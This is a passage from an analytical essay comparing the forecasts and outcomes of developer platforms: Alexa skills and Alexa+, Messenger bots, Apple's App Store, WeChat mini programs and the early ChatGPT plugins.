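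Nick Schwab, a developer at Ford who had written a white-noise skill, told Bloomberg that Amazon's subsidy programme was "meant to be a launchpad" until developers could build businesses that paid for themselves. That is a sensible reason for a subsidy, because a platform below its critical mass may have to pay one side to join until the other side arrives. A subsidy is a bad sign only if developers' other income fails to grow, since the platform owner is then paying them in place of customers who haven't come.

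Developers' other income didn't grow much. Amazon prohibited most advertising on Alexa. From 2018 developers could sell extras and subscriptions inside their skills, and Amazon kept 30%. Its $1.4 million share for the first ten months of 2019 implies total sales of about $4.7 million, of which developers received $3.3 million. If the 31,238 developers whom Edu and colleagues counted in May 2019 had shared this equally, each would have received about $105.

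The skill maker Tom Hewitson said some customers objected to paying because they had already bought the Alexa device. The developer with the large rewards told Seymour and colleagues that two-thirds of the users who agreed to buy dropped out when Alexa connected them to the skill, and two-thirds of the rest dropped out while paying, so about one in nine completed a purchase. The British company Musicplode had a music quiz with a large audience, thanks partly to Amazon's promotion, but early subscriptions did not cover the cost of licensing and streaming the songs.

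Amazon began to cut the rewards anyway. During 2019 many developers saw their payments fall by more than half. Voicebot's sources thought that Amazon had changed the formula in the US and Britain to spread the money more widely and to push successful developers into selling things. The change worked in a few cases. Bloomberg later reported that Amazon had also started to shrink the total pool in 2020, when it was trying to reduce Alexa's losses. The professional whose payments had peaked at $30,000 by then rarely got more than $1,000 a month, even though more people were using the skills.

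Seymour and colleagues interviewed 30 developers and analysed 27 of the interviews. Half of the 30 had built voice apps as part of their main job. Almost none of the hobbyists had made any money, and some had worked for T-shirts or socks from Amazon. One professional, who had closed their own business and taken a job at a bank, had met a maker of Alexa games who was earning "dozens of dollars a month" after four or five years. Only a few of the 27 had much experience of earning money from voice apps, so the study can't be used to estimate average income, but it does explain why small developers left.

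One developer accused Amazon of absorbing a skill's feature. The developer said that Amazon had delayed the skill's certification and then rejected it under a newly added rule. About six weeks later, a company owned by Amazon launched a skill with the same feature. This is only the developer's account, and other developers complained that certification was merely inconsistent, with testers rejecting features they had passed many times before. Developers had little defence in either case, because Amazon controlled their access to customers.

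In 2022 Google dropped third-party voice apps from its Assistant and told developers to add voice commands to Android apps instead. Some developers had been using software that let them write a voice app once and run it on both Alexa and Google Assistant, partly to depend less on either company. To stay on Google Assistant, they now also had to build an Android app.

Amazon ended its rewards and free hosting credits for skills in June 2024, when the store had more than 160,000 skills. It told Bloomberg that the programmes had "run their course" and that fewer than 1% of developers were using them (*Amazon to Stop Paying Developers to Create Apps For Alexa*, 2024). If Amazon's percentage is right, very few developers had ever received much support, and most skills had been built without an income. One developer, who made skills as charity, wrote on Hackaday that most of their users were visually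 impaired and that some spent hours a day with the skills. That developer was hurrying to move the data elsewhere before the credits ended.

### What people did use

In early 2017 VoiceLabs found that most people used voice assistants for music and other audio, then for controlling home devices. Skills from brands and business services accounted for a tiny share, according to MarTech's *By end of 2017 there will be more than 30 million*. The order had barely changed by 2020, when eMarketer expected 81% of smart-speaker users to listen to audio and 78% to ask questions, but only 26% to buy anything, according to Retail Dive. In repeated Voicebot surveys, the most popular uses were music, simple questions and setting timers.

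Amazon built many of these functions itself. Others were versions of services that large companies such as Spotify already ran. Spotify already had subscribers and a payment system, so it needed Alexa only as another way to play songs. But a person with a new idea for a skill needed Alexa to provide the whole audience and most of the income.

Established companies could also gain without selling anything. A developer who built voice apps for large firms told Seymour and colleagues that if half a percent of people who would have phoned a call centre asked Alexa instead, the client saved thousands a day. In September 2019 Dave Limp, then head of Amazon's devices business, said billions of dollars a year were flowing through Alexa to other companies. He was counting the makers of Alexa-compatible devices and businesses that took orders by voice, so the figure can be true even though skills themselves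 earned almost nothing.

The claim that skills would replace phone apps proved wrong. By 2020 a number of voice developers were turning their skills into phone apps to reach more people. The year after Amazon began cutting the rewards, Voicebot wrote that no one appeared to be building "the next Zynga" on voice alone. Zynga had earned its money from its players, not from Facebook.

### Alexa+ and its chosen partners

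Amazon has since rebuilt the assistant with generative AI. The new version, Alexa+, launched in the US in February 2026, free for Prime members and $19.99 a month for others (Forkast, *Amazon is turning your living room into a checkout counter*). It runs on Echo devices and tablets, in a phone app and on the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*).

Outside services now connect to Alexa+ as add-ons. Developers can build an add-on with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI assistants find and use outside tools. The developer provides the tools and data, and Alexa+ interprets the customer's requests, so developers no longer have to guess in advance how people will phrase them.

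Alexa+ also removes the need to remember names. Customers can browse a store, but Alexa+ will also suggest an add-on when it seems relevant. *Build for Alexa+*, published by Amazon, describes this as "No name recognition required". If somebody mentions a problem with a washing machine, Alexa+ may offer to find a repairer through Thumbtack, a marketplace for home services. This fixes the worst fault of the old skills, but it gives Amazon more power over distribution. Users could ask for a skill if they remembered its name, whereas Amazon's software chooses which service to suggest, much as Facebook once decided how many messages an app could send.

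Amazon has also become selective about who may build. In September 2026 its developer page offered the tools only to "select partners" working directly with its staff. In July Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) named Canva, Headspace, Lyft, Priceline and Virgin Atlantic among the first companies that would build with MCP later in the year. *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026) reported that the travel company eDreams ODIGEO added holiday booking in October. These companies already have customers and income elsewhere, so they can keep a little-used add-on running without payments from Amazon. A payment service that uses the card already on a customer's Amazon account may also help with the buyers who used to give up halfway. The hobbyists and small studios who filled the old store have no obvious place in this arrangement.

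The evidence on use is thin so far, and all of it comes from Amazon. The company says that customers talk to Alexa+ two to three times as much as they did to the old Alexa and use its connected services six times as much. It hasn't published the starting level, so use of those services could still be low. It also reports that people who upgrade increase their use of smart-home controls by nearly 50% in the first month. But people are most likely to be trying things out in that month, and Amazon hasn't published how many customers return to a particular add-on in the second week.

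## Messenger bots, 2016 to 2018

On 12 April 2016 Facebook let outside developers build bots, programs that exchange messages with users, for its chat app Messenger. Microsoft had announced tools for building bots two weeks earlier, and Kik, a chat app popular with teenagers, had opened a bot shop one week earlier. Messenger bot makers seemed to have an easier start than Alexa's developers because their users already had the app, it had a screen and a keyboard, and more than 900 million people used it every month.

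### The forecasts

Chris Messina, who led Uber's work with developers, declared in a post on 19 January that 2016 would be the year of "conversational commerce". He expected shopping apps and messaging apps to merge soon, according to *2016 Will Be the Year of Conversational Commerce*, getAbstract's summary of the post. That month, the investor Sam Lessin wrote in Slow Ventures' *On Bots, Conversational Apps and Fin* (2016) that the shift to bots would be "far more disruptive and interesting" than the move from websites to phone apps.

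On 30 March Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told developers that talking to computers could matter as much as the graphical interface, the web or the touch screen had, and that bots were "like new applications" (transcript, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson*, 2016). Four months later, Microsoft's *Progress in the shift to conversational computing* (2016) made the stronger claim that "bots are the new apps". Just before Facebook's launch, Ted Livingston, Kik's chief executive, predicted that chat would be the world's next great operating system and that "bots will be the new websites" (*The future of chat isn't AI*).

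Most of these people had something to sell. Lessin was building Fin, an assistant that combined software with human helpers, Livingston ran a bot platform, and Microsoft wanted to sell the tools.

In September 2016, the research firm Gartner (2016) announced a "post-app era", while adding that apps were not going away. In October, Gartner (2016) predicted that 20% of brands would abandon their mobile apps by 2019. A year later, Gartner (2017) predicted that by 2021 more than half of enterprises would spend more each year on bots than on developing traditional mobile apps. Their dates and numbers make these predictions easier to score than "bots are the new apps", but they are still hard to score because Gartner did not say which brands or enterprises to count. In a survey that Gartner (2017) published in June 2017, 52% of respondents had begun investigating, exploring or piloting bots or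 virtual assistants. That 52% included any company that had run one small pilot, even if it was spending far more on apps.

### Four premises

The forecasters started from much the same premises. The most reliable was that people spend their phone time in a few apps, including messengers. *Bots*, a sceptical note from the research firm Forrester, put the share of time that consumers spent in just five apps at 84%. Messenger kept growing, but people opened it to talk to friends. By the middle of the year Lessin was pointing out that a bot in a messenger competes for attention with friends and family, who are far more engaging.

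Forecasters also believed that people were tired of installing apps. Zuckerberg told the launch audience that "no one wants to install an app for each business" (SiliconANGLE, 2016). Livingston's example was a baseball fan who wants a beer brought to his seat. To use the stadium's app, the fan must find it, download it, create an account, enter a card number and work out how to order. With a bot, he scans a code on the seat in front and answers a few questions. This is a good argument for something a person does once or twice a year, but it weakens with more frequent use. Installing an app puts an icon on the phone's home screen, which reminds the owner to come back. Lessin saw this in January and called the missing installation step "a double-edged sword" because it made bots easier to try and easier to forget. Alexa skills were also easy to forget.

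WeChat, China's leading messenger, seemed to prove that services could work inside a chat app. Nadella said that a Microsoft executive's 80-year-old mother, who had found websites and app stores too difficult, happily used WeChat to deal with businesses. He took this as evidence of "the power of human language". On the same day Benedict Evans, an analyst at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in *Chat bots, conversation and AI as an interface* that much of what people did with outside services in WeChat happened on web pages that opened inside the app. WeChat users were mostly tapping, not typing requests to a machine. By August Livingston had come to share this view, writing that WeChat had no major service based on conversation. Forecasters had correctly seen that services could work in a messenger, but they misjudged how WeChat's users would use them.

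The weakest premise was that software could now understand ordinary language. Phil Libin, a co-founder of the note-taking company Evernote, argued in Xconomy's *A Charge of Bots* that AI and language processing had recently become "good enough" for a mass audience. Nadella had reason to be more careful, because a week before his speech Microsoft had launched Tay, a chatbot that went wrong so quickly that he told the audience it was "back to the drawing board".

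In Slow Ventures' *Bot Check-In*, written at the end of 2016, Lessin called the available language tools "90% solutions at best". Errors compound over a conversation. A bot that interprets each message correctly 90% of the time will get through a five-message order without a mistake only 59% of the time. Lessin guessed that each further step, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, would take about ten times as much data and effort.

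### What a bot could do and how people found one

A developer's program received what a user typed in Messenger and sent back text, images, buttons or a row of products to swipe through. Facebook's *How To Build Bots for Messenger* suggested using bots to send weather updates, confirm hotel bookings and deliver receipts (Rosenberg, 2016). More than 40 companies joined at the launch, including CNN, eBay and Walmart. David Marcus, the head of Messenger, demonstrated a bot from the shopping service Spring and joked that people would spend more money than they expected (Fortune, 2016). The bots may have been less capable than the demonstrations suggested, since Facebook had given developers only two weeks to build the first ones.

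Users could reach a business on Messenger by searching for it, scanning a code, or following a link or button on the company's website or in an email. A company could also match phone numbers to message its existing customers on Messenger instead of by text. In July 2016 Facebook listed these tools on a product page, where it also barred developers from sending marketing or promotional messages through the interface.

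These tools mostly helped companies reach people who already knew them. In 2007, new users of a Facebook app advertised it to their friends just by using it, but chats with a bot were private and did not advertise it this way. Lessin wrote in Slow Ventures' *Bots in 2016* (2016) that the 2007 platform had given developers enough distribution to start a gold rush, while the new bot platforms offered no meaningful distribution. He conceded that weak distribution might be an unavoidable result of Facebook's size, and Facebook had good reason not to repeat the spam of 2007.

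In September 2016, Facebook began selling News Feed ads that opened a chat with the advertiser's bot (Rosenberg (2016), in *New Messenger Platform Features*). Evans had joked in March that companies really wanted bots to let them stop paying Facebook so much for new customers, but with these ads they could pay Facebook to bring customers to their bots.

### The first year

Facebook counted over 11,000 Messenger bots by 1 July 2016 (Rosenberg, 2016, *Bots for Messenger*) and over 30,000 by mid-September, with 34,000 developers working on them. *Messenger Platform 2.0 Debuts at F8* (Larionov, 2017) reported that by April 2017 Messenger had more than 100,000 bots active each month and 1.2 billion users. Facebook did not define an active bot or say how many people used a typical one.

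In August 2016, four months after the launch, the venture capitalist Fred Wilson wrote in AVC's *Checking In On Chat Bots* that he could barely think of one hit bot on Messenger, Kik, Slack or Telegram. He had reason to look for one, since he had invested in Kik, where developers had built more than 20,000 bots. Livingston had just written that AI-driven bots had disappointed and that users did not want conversational interfaces. According to TOPBOTS, Kik had features such as invitations and mentions to help bots spread among friends. It still had no hit, which suggests that better distribution would not have been enough for Messenger.

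The next month Marcus admitted that Facebook's launch had been overhyped (Engadget, *Facebook Messenger chief admits bot launch was 'overhyped'*, 2016). Slack, a workplace chat app, had created an $80 million fund for bot startups (Griffith, *Bot Brigade Set to Arrive at Facebook's F8 Conference*, 2016). In October Fortune ran the headline "Slack's CEO Suggests Bots Are Overhyped", although Slack kept investing. News publishers had been among the first to build bots, and Nieman Lab reported that few had lived up to the hype. Users complained that CNN's Messenger bot was slow and sent too many messages.

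Lessin's mid-year assessment is the best account of why people didn't return. He wrote that most bots were worse versions of existing apps. Ordering a car, for example, works very well in an app and is slower in a message thread. Bot makers had told him that they had a tiny group of very heavy users and a large number who tried the bot once and left. This evidence is second-hand and has no figures, but Lessin had no motive to invent it, since he was still enthusiastic about bots and had a company in the business.

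Some early partners began to leave. The clothing retailer Everlane announced in early 2017 that it would stop using Messenger and return to email. According to Dice's *Bots*, Everlane had used Messenger to send notifications and found that email did this better, so its departure shows little about how well conversational bots worked. Spring, whose bot Marcus had demonstrated on stage, kept going, but customers found the bot hard to use and less personal than they expected, according to Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot*.

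Facebook responded by making bots less conversational. In September 2016 it conceded that people were sometimes unsure how to begin with a bot, and added a welcome screen (Facebook's *More Seamless, More Ways to Share, More Ways to Buy, More Context* (2016)). The Messenger team's predictions for 2017, published in VentureBeat, began with "More structure, less conversation". Around the start of March it introduced a permanent menu and let developers turn off typing, so that users could only press buttons. Syd Lawrence, whose company built bots, told The Register (*Confirmed* (2017)) that "No one wants to talk to a chatbot". He also said that one of its bots performed almost 10,000% better than the client's mobile website on one task, but this was the best case of someone selling bots, so it is weak evidence about bots in general.

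### The "70% failure rate"

In February 2017 The Information reported that Facebook was changing its plans for Messenger after two years of little success with commerce. The report was the source of the best-known number about bots. In tests, Facebook's technology could fulfil only about 30% of requests without human agents, according to a Register story that Sophos (2017) quotes. Journalists turned this into a "70% failure rate", as in MediaPost's headline *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate*.

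The figure is a share of requests, so it does not mean that 70% of bots failed. If a bot resolves 30 of 100 requests and passes the other 70 to staff, who resolve 65, its "failure rate" is 70% even though 95 customers got what they wanted. The measure also misses the failure of a bot that answers every question correctly but that nobody uses. Dice's article misquotes the original as 30% of requests "with" human agents, which reverses the meaning.

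Digiday and Dice both repeated the number without saying how many requests or which bots the tests covered, and MediaPost got no confirmation from Facebook in time for its article. The number is still reasonable evidence that the language premise was false, particularly as Lessin had reached the same conclusion from building his own bot. It doesn't measure how many users came back or how many companies gave up.

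Whether 30% is a bad result depends on the business. A company with a large call centre would be glad to have software deal with three enquiries in ten, and some firms have saved money when Alexa handled far fewer. Combining software and staff could still go wrong. Customers of 1-800-Flowers sometimes got two replies in the same Messenger thread, one from a bot selling flowers and one from a human agent. A vice president told The Information that the two "kept stepping on one another".

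Facebook began testing M, a free assistant meant to serve everybody, in August 2015. People could ask M for almost anything by text, and software drafted the answers. When a draft made no sense, a human contractor wrote a better one, which also gave the software an example to learn from (BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*). Contractors did this around the clock for more than two years, and the test never grew beyond about 2,000 people in the US. Handling 30% of requests without human help was far too low a rate for a service open to everybody. If a billion users had each sent one request a month, contractors would have had to help with 700 million requests a month. Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018, according to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018), but kept M suggestions, a feature that monitors a chat between friends and offers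 a relevant button, such as one for booking a cab.

### The sceptics

On 11 April 2016, the day before Facebook's launch, the Forrester analysts Julie Ask and Michael Facemire wrote that bots would be "a tool or an enabler rather than 'the next big thing.'" They gave three reasons. Apps such as Uber and Yelp were already so convenient that bots would struggle to beat them. The technology was not sophisticated enough, and consumers would not put up with machines that asked them dumb questions. Developer tools were immature.

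Their verdict was right, and so were the points about convenience and technology. The tools were also poor, but developers still built 11,000 Messenger bots in under three months. Forrester's note did not cover how people would find a bot, why they would return or how its maker would earn money, and these problems caused much of the failure. Lessin was optimistic about bots, but his doubts about his own forecast were a better guide to what went wrong than the sceptics' objections. In January his concerns were that bots would struggle to stay visible to users and that the platforms had not settled the business terms. By the summer he was also listing the lack of distribution.

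Forrester was also less sceptical than its headline, "Not So Fast", suggests. Ask and Facemire agreed that bots that talk with consumers were coming, and expected chat platforms to play "a critical role" in the next stage of mobile technology. They gave no date or probability for this, so their note, which deserves a good score for 2016, can't be scored for any later year.

Evans and his colleague Connie Chan came closer to the mechanism. On 1 April Chan asked on Twitter why texting would be better than a web page if it took longer than clicking a button (Fortune (2016)). Evans added that a user facing an empty chat box does not know what the bot can do, so bots would work best for narrow tasks where the user already knew what to ask. A year later the advertising executive Joe Corr likewise told Digiday that, in his experience, bots with one structured job, like Domino's pizza ordering, had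 been easy, while bots that tried to chat had become the problem.

The distinction matters for later forecasts because a chatbot that understood people properly would solve the problem of poor language technology but wouldn't answer Chan's objection that typing can be slower than tapping. Livingston made the same point while promoting bots, when he told Fortune that ordering a pizza through a conversation is a lot of work "even if the AI on the other side is perfect". The 2016 bots had both problems, so their failure can't show how much each one mattered.

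### The five claims, and what survived

The forecasters were right about reach and supply. Messenger added about 300 million monthly users in a year, and developers built tens of thousands of bots.

The evidence suggests that people did not keep using the bots, but it comes mostly from what developers told investors and is weaker than VoiceLabs' retention figures for Alexa skills. The investment firm Betaworks defended bots by arguing that phone apps had also needed 18 to 24 months to become more than copies of websites. That was a fair reason not to give up in August 2016. By April 2018, when the 24 months were up, Facebook had closed M and moved its bots towards menus and web pages, making them more like the websites and apps they were supposed to replace.

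The income claim has even less support. At the end of 2016, Lessin could see no clear way to make money from messaging platforms in the US. Facebook had added payments to Messenger, but the surest source of revenue was Facebook's own ads that opened a chat, and bot owners paid Facebook for those. Dice quotes Marcus conceding that bots were not yet "good enough to basically replace traditional app interfaces and experiences".

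Bots lasted longest where a company already had customers and wanted to answer them more cheaply. In 2018 Gartner said that fewer than 2% of customer-service operations had used chatbots or virtual assistants in 2017, and predicted that a quarter would by 2020 (MediaPost's *Businesses Moving To Chatbots, AI; Away From Mobile Apps*). That low figure, more than a year after the Messenger launch, shows that much of the earlier activity was experimental. Gartner expected companies to put these assistants on their own websites and apps as well as in messengers. For customer service, companies often didn't need to keep a working bot in Facebook, a possibility Evans had raised in March 2016.

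## Two ecosystems that succeeded: Apple's App Store and WeChat mini programs

Facebook apps, Alexa skills and Messenger bots suffered from poor distribution, low repeat use and dependence on the platform owner. Knowing about these problems helps a forecaster only if successful platforms avoided them. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and WeChat introduced mini programs, small apps that run inside it, in January 2017. Both drew hundreds of millions of people to software from outside developers, and both had more of these problems than one might expect.

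### What forecasters expected of the App Store

For its first year, the iPhone had almost no software except Apple's own. In March 2008 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, said that the company did not expect to profit from the App Store, because its 30% share of sales would only cover the running costs. *Will the App Store be a cash cow for Apple?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008) compared two analysts' forecasts from that June. Toni Sacconaghi of Bernstein Research expected at most $150 million in app sales by the end of 2009, while Gene Munster of Piper Jaffray expected $780 million in 2009 alone.

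Both assumed that the average owner would buy two apps at $5 each, which Sacconaghi thought generous because half of iPod owners had never bought anything from Apple's iTunes Store. They disagreed mainly about the number of owners. Sacconaghi projected 25 million iPhones by the end of 2009, while Munster included the iPod touch, a music player that could run the same apps, and projected 78 million devices.

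Munster also gave a range, from $416 million to $1.2 billion. He noted that 32% of iPhone owners played a game at least once a month, compared with 45% of all smartphone owners. According to AppleInsider, he attributed the difference to outside developers not yet being able to make iPhone games, which was a good argument that there was unmet demand. He also cited a sold-out developer conference with 5,200 people and his own informal survey of 20 programmers there. Both are evidence of supply, the same kind that misled forecasters about Alexa skills and bots.

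In the first month, people downloaded 60 million apps and spent about $30 million (Fortune, 2008). At that rate, sales would take five months to pass Sacconaghi's ceiling for the whole period. Jobs told the Wall Street Journal that the store would soon reach half a billion dollars a year and might one day be a $1 billion market. By early December, the store had 10,000 apps and 300 million downloads (Fortune, 2008), and in April 2009 Apple announced the billionth download (Apple, 2009).

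Outsiders still disagreed about how much money this meant. AppleInsider's *Apple's App Store already nearing pace of $1 billion business?* reported an analyst's estimate of $203 million in sales for the last quarter of 2008. An investor quoted by VentureBeat estimated $70 million to $160 million for the entire first billion downloads, assuming that people had paid for only 25 to 50 million of them. The investor's estimate looks too low, since nine months at the first month's pace would have brought in $270 million.

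After three years, Apple (2011) reported 15 billion downloads, 425,000 apps, more than 200 million users and over $2.5 billion paid to developers. If developers received 70%, customers had spent about $3.6 billion, or $18 each. The analysts' guess of $10 per person was therefore sensible, and the forecast depended far more on how many people would own the devices. Jobs's guess of $1 billion was much too low. MacStories' *Steve Jobs Interview Covering the First Month of the App Store* reports that Apple had paid developers $100 billion by 2018, when the Journal released the full interview.

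### Most apps did badly too

Apple's $2.5 billion works out at about $5,900 per app over three years. This average is a poor guide to what a typical developer earned, and Apple did not publish how it divided the money among developers. But it shows the difference in scale between Apple's store and Amazon's, where developers' share of sales inside Alexa skills came to about $39 per skill in the first ten months of 2019.

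Phone apps also lose most of their new users. The analytics firm Localytics found that one in four people abandoned a new app after a single session, according to IMD's *Beyond copying Apple, here's how WeChat is unseating the first app store*. The App Store overcame this because people tried so many apps. Fifteen billion downloads among 200 million users is 75 each, and at the 11% one-week retention of iPhone apps, each person would have kept about eight. This estimate is very rough, because the retention figure is from a later period and some people downloaded the same app twice, but a person who tried five Alexa skills, each with a 3% chance of lasting into the second week, would probably have kept none.

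Many phone apps end up abandoned. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) looked up household-device control apps for Android that researchers had collected in 2022. In one collection, 63.3% of the apps were no longer in Google's store and another 23% had not been updated for more than two years. Device apps may fare worse than most because they lose their purpose when the manufacturer drops the device. Some large companies had also replaced their apps rather than abandoning them. No similar count for Apple's store seems to exist.

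Apple had as much power over its developers as Facebook had over its own. It approved every app and charged the same 30% commission that Facebook and Amazon later did. In 2008 it rejected the app Podcaster for duplicating part of iTunes. In 2019, a year after adding its own Screen Time controls to the iPhone, it removed or restricted several outside parental-control apps, citing children's privacy.

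### How a mini program works

A café that uses WeChat mini programs might print a QR code on its tables. When a customer scans the code with WeChat, the app downloads the café's mini program and opens its menu, with no separate app to install. *A Measurement Study of Wechat Mini-Apps* (Zhang, Turkistani et al., 2021) collected 1.33 million mini programs and found that they averaged 1.6 megabytes, compared with 18 megabytes for Android apps. The customer doesn't need to create an account, because the developer can use WeChat's own login with a single line of code. Tencent, which owns WeChat, also runs the payment service inside it.

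The customer then taps the items to order. The mini program calls a WeChat function to collect the money, and the customer approves the payment, typically with a PIN. Nearly 62% of the mini programs in the 2021 study contained this function. People already knew how to pay through WeChat because it had turned the Chinese custom of giving cash in red envelopes into a chat feature. More than 400 million people took part in its New Year's Eve campaign in 2016, according to Harvard D3's *Tencent's Wechat*. WeChat had also tested scanned codes with a few shops before making them part of its payment system, according to London Business School's *WeChat*.

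People can also open a mini program by searching for it, following a link a friend sent in a chat, or tapping a button in another mini program. Few of these steps involve conversation, although forecasters in 2016 took WeChat as proof that people wanted to talk to software.

WeChat had tried conversation. Grover (2016), who worked on WeChat, described the attempt in *Conversational UIs*, published eight days after Facebook opened Messenger to bots. From 2012, businesses could run WeChat accounts that users could message. The Guangzhou metro's account asked people to reply with numbers, as a telephone hotline does, because typing a request in Chinese took longer. WeChat later added menus with three tabs that could open web pages, as well as speech recognition and language processing. Grover wrote that the additions that helped users were those that moved away from conversation.

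Grover counted more than 73 taps to order a pizza in Microsoft's bot demonstration and 16 to order one from Pizza Hut in WeChat, including six for his PIN. He was not neutral, but anyone can repeat the count. WeChat's advantage over ordinary phone apps came mostly from sparing users the work of installing an app, logging in, setting up payment and managing notifications.

### From flop to 450 million daily users

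Mini programs launched with strict limits on distribution. According to TechNode (2016), they would have no entry point inside WeChat, so people would have to scan a code. Tencent Cloud Developer's *Zhang Xiaolong's Talk on WeChat Mini Programs* summarises the rules that Allen Zhang, WeChat's creator, set out before the launch. There would be no store, no games, no unrequested notifications and no sharing to Moments, WeChat's news feed. Search would be limited to prevent abuse. Facebook, by contrast, had started with loose rules.

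Forecasts went well beyond this design. Quartz ran a headline about Chinese smartphone owners who would "never have to download an app again". *小程序或许并非如你所想* ("Mini programs may not be what you think"; Wang, 2017) described users threatening to delete all their apps and an industry expecting mini programs to overturn the app market. WeChat's own examples were modest: scanning a code at a bus stop to see when the next bus would come, or at a station to buy a ticket. One of its developers told Wang that a person might not need such a service again for a week or a month. TMTPost's *Everything You Need To Know About WeChat's New Cloud-Based App Platform* forecast more cautiously that simple tools and rarely used apps would suffer most.

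Wang found that the press had turned from praise to doubt in little more than a week. TechNode (2017) reported that Thomas Graziani, who ran a WeChat marketing consultancy, told a panel in February that mini programs had no future. About a month after the launch, the research firm iiMedia surveyed users and developers. Fewer than 10% of developers said they would continue, and 11.5% of users said they would keep using mini programs instead of going back to the equivalent app (*WeChat's 'instant apps' are falling flat*, a Tech in Asia story reposted by sammfeaster, 2017). A consultant quoted by Webcertain blamed the difficulty of finding and opening mini programs.

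In late March WeChat began letting individuals, not only organisations, build mini programs, and let businesses open them from the menus of their existing WeChat accounts, according to China Internet Watch. Daily use began to grow faster that same week. The timing suggests that distribution had been the obstacle, although nobody can separate the effects of several changes made at once. Over the first seven months the number of users rose more than thirteenfold, and time spent rose from 1.6 minutes in February to 3.6 in July, according to data in TechNode (2017).

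By January 2018, 170 million people were using mini programs every day, and developers had made 580,000 of them, according to WeChat figures in TechNode (2018). The number of programs passed a million within about two years, according to KrASIA's *WeChat now has over 1.5m third-party mini-apps developers*. But in January 2019 Allen Zhang told developers that he could not yet call mini programs a success and would give them another two or three years, as Caixin Global's *WeChat Creator Takes On All Comers in Four-Hour Speech* (2019) reported. He was right to be patient. In 2021 there were more than 3 million mini programs with 450 million daily users, according to ChoZan's *What are WeChat Mini Programs?*, and by 2023 there were about 4 million programs. More recent estimates put monthly users above 900 million, compared with 1.4 billion for WeChat as a whole at the end of 2025.

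Financial figures are less complete. CGTN (2026) reported that cross-border transactions in mini programs rose by more than 70% in the second half of 2025, but did not give the starting level. Tencent's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes rapid growth in the use of its Mini Shops, Mini Games and other mini programs, but gives no totals.

Mini programs took over many small tasks that few people would have installed an app for, but they did not replace phone apps. Tencent's own sales of virtual items in app-based games also rose in 2025.

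### Unused listings and a powerful owner

WeChat shows a rating for a mini program only when enough people have rated it. In the 2021 study, 332,097 of the 1.33 million had one, so about three-quarters had too few ratings. Zhang, Yang and Lin (2023), in *Don't Leak Your Keys*, found a calendar that its developer had not updated since January 2017, the month mini programs launched. Nobody has a full list of mini programs, so Ferrari, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *MiniZoo*, searched WeChat for one keyword after another and had collected 13,009 by 9 November 2026. After roughly two months, about 9% of these had more than one version on record. The researchers' software did not check each one regularly and could have missed updates, so 9% is a minimum for the share that developers still maintain.

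Good listings can go unnoticed too. Players could reach the puzzle game *Sheep a Sheep* only through WeChat, and it spent months in obscurity before it became a hit, according to Sixth Tone's *Behind the Numbers* (2024). (WeChat had dropped its ban on games by then.)

Tencent decides which mini programs get attention. WeChat gives highly rated ones more visibility and can make poorly rated ones inaccessible for a time. In 2019 Allen Zhang promised to treat all companies equally and conceded that WeChat might not have done this well in the past. Tencent also sells ads that open mini programs directly, and collects fees from merchants in its own Mini Shops. In March 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company was building AI agents that would use mini programs on people's behalf, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent to Double AI Spending, President Says*. Tencent's software might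 then choose among competing mini programs, as Alexa+ already chooses among its partners.

Many developers can accept this because their mini program supports another business. Education, health products, home decoration and fruit selling were among the largest categories in 2021. A fruit seller earns money from fruit and needs the mini program only to make ordering easier. Nobody seems to have published what a typical developer earns from the software itself.

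### What the successes had in common

The table compares the two successes with the three failures on four conditions. The entries are judgements based on the evidence for each case.

| Condition | App Store | WeChat mini programs | Facebook apps | Alexa skills | Messenger bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment already set up | Yes, through iTunes accounts | Yes, and used daily in shops | No | Partly: cards on file, but no sales in skills until 2018 | No, added after launch |
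| A need that recurs | Yes, such as games | Yes, ordering and paying | Only for some games | For a few, such as sleep sounds | Rarely |
| Distribution outside the store | Developers' own advertising, then an icon on the phone | Codes in shops, links in chats | Friends' messages, until Facebook limited them | Little | Codes and links, but little reason to use them |
| Tasks the host could not do itself | Yes | Yes, outside businesses' services | Yes | Few that people wanted | Yes, but phone apps already did them |

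No single condition separates the successes from the failures. Amazon had its customers' payment cards, yet Alexa skills sold very little. Messenger had scannable codes, as WeChat did, but a customer in a Chinese café was already holding a phone to pay, so the WeChat code on the table appeared when it was useful. Facebook games met a recurring need and had excellent distribution, and they made Zynga rich until Facebook reduced that distribution.

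Only the App Store and mini programs met all four conditions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who knows how five cases turned out can find four conditions that fit them. They are better treated as questions to ask about a new platform than as a test it must pass.

These cases are mainly useful for showing which problems are not enough to predict failure. Both ecosystems succeeded despite many neglected listings, low retention for the average listing and an owner that could change the terms at will. WeChat also succeeded despite having no store and, at first, worse distribution than Messenger.

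Early disappointment doesn't reliably predict failure. Fred Wilson's doubts about Messenger bots after four months turned out to be right. Mini programs looked worse after one month, when nine in ten developers did not plan to continue, yet they had 170 million daily users within a year. In February 2017, a forecaster had no good way to tell the two cases apart using only usage figures. Better clues were that WeChat's users already paid by scanning codes and that WeChat could fix the main complaint by changing its own rules.

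## ChatGPT plugins and the GPT Store, 2023 to 2026

In 2016, Messenger's bots misunderstood people, and typing a request was often slower than tapping a button. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, largely solved the first problem, so it was a good test of whether poor language technology had been holding conversational platforms back. OpenAI's first two attempts to bring outside developers into ChatGPT were the 2023 plugins, which lasted about a year, and custom GPTs, which it plans to retire in December 2026.

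### The 2023 plugins

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. Each one connected ChatGPT to an outside service, such as a travel site. The developer wrote a plain-language description of what the service could do and what information it needed. When someone who had installed the plugin asked for a flight, ChatGPT read the description, sent a request to the travel site and put the reply into words. Developers of Alexa skills had to guess how people would phrase their requests, but plugin developers could leave the interpretation to the model.

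Many commentators compared the launch with the opening of Apple's App Store. The comparison suggested that people would keep using plugins and developers would earn a living from them, but it had no date or threshold, so nobody can score it as a forecast.

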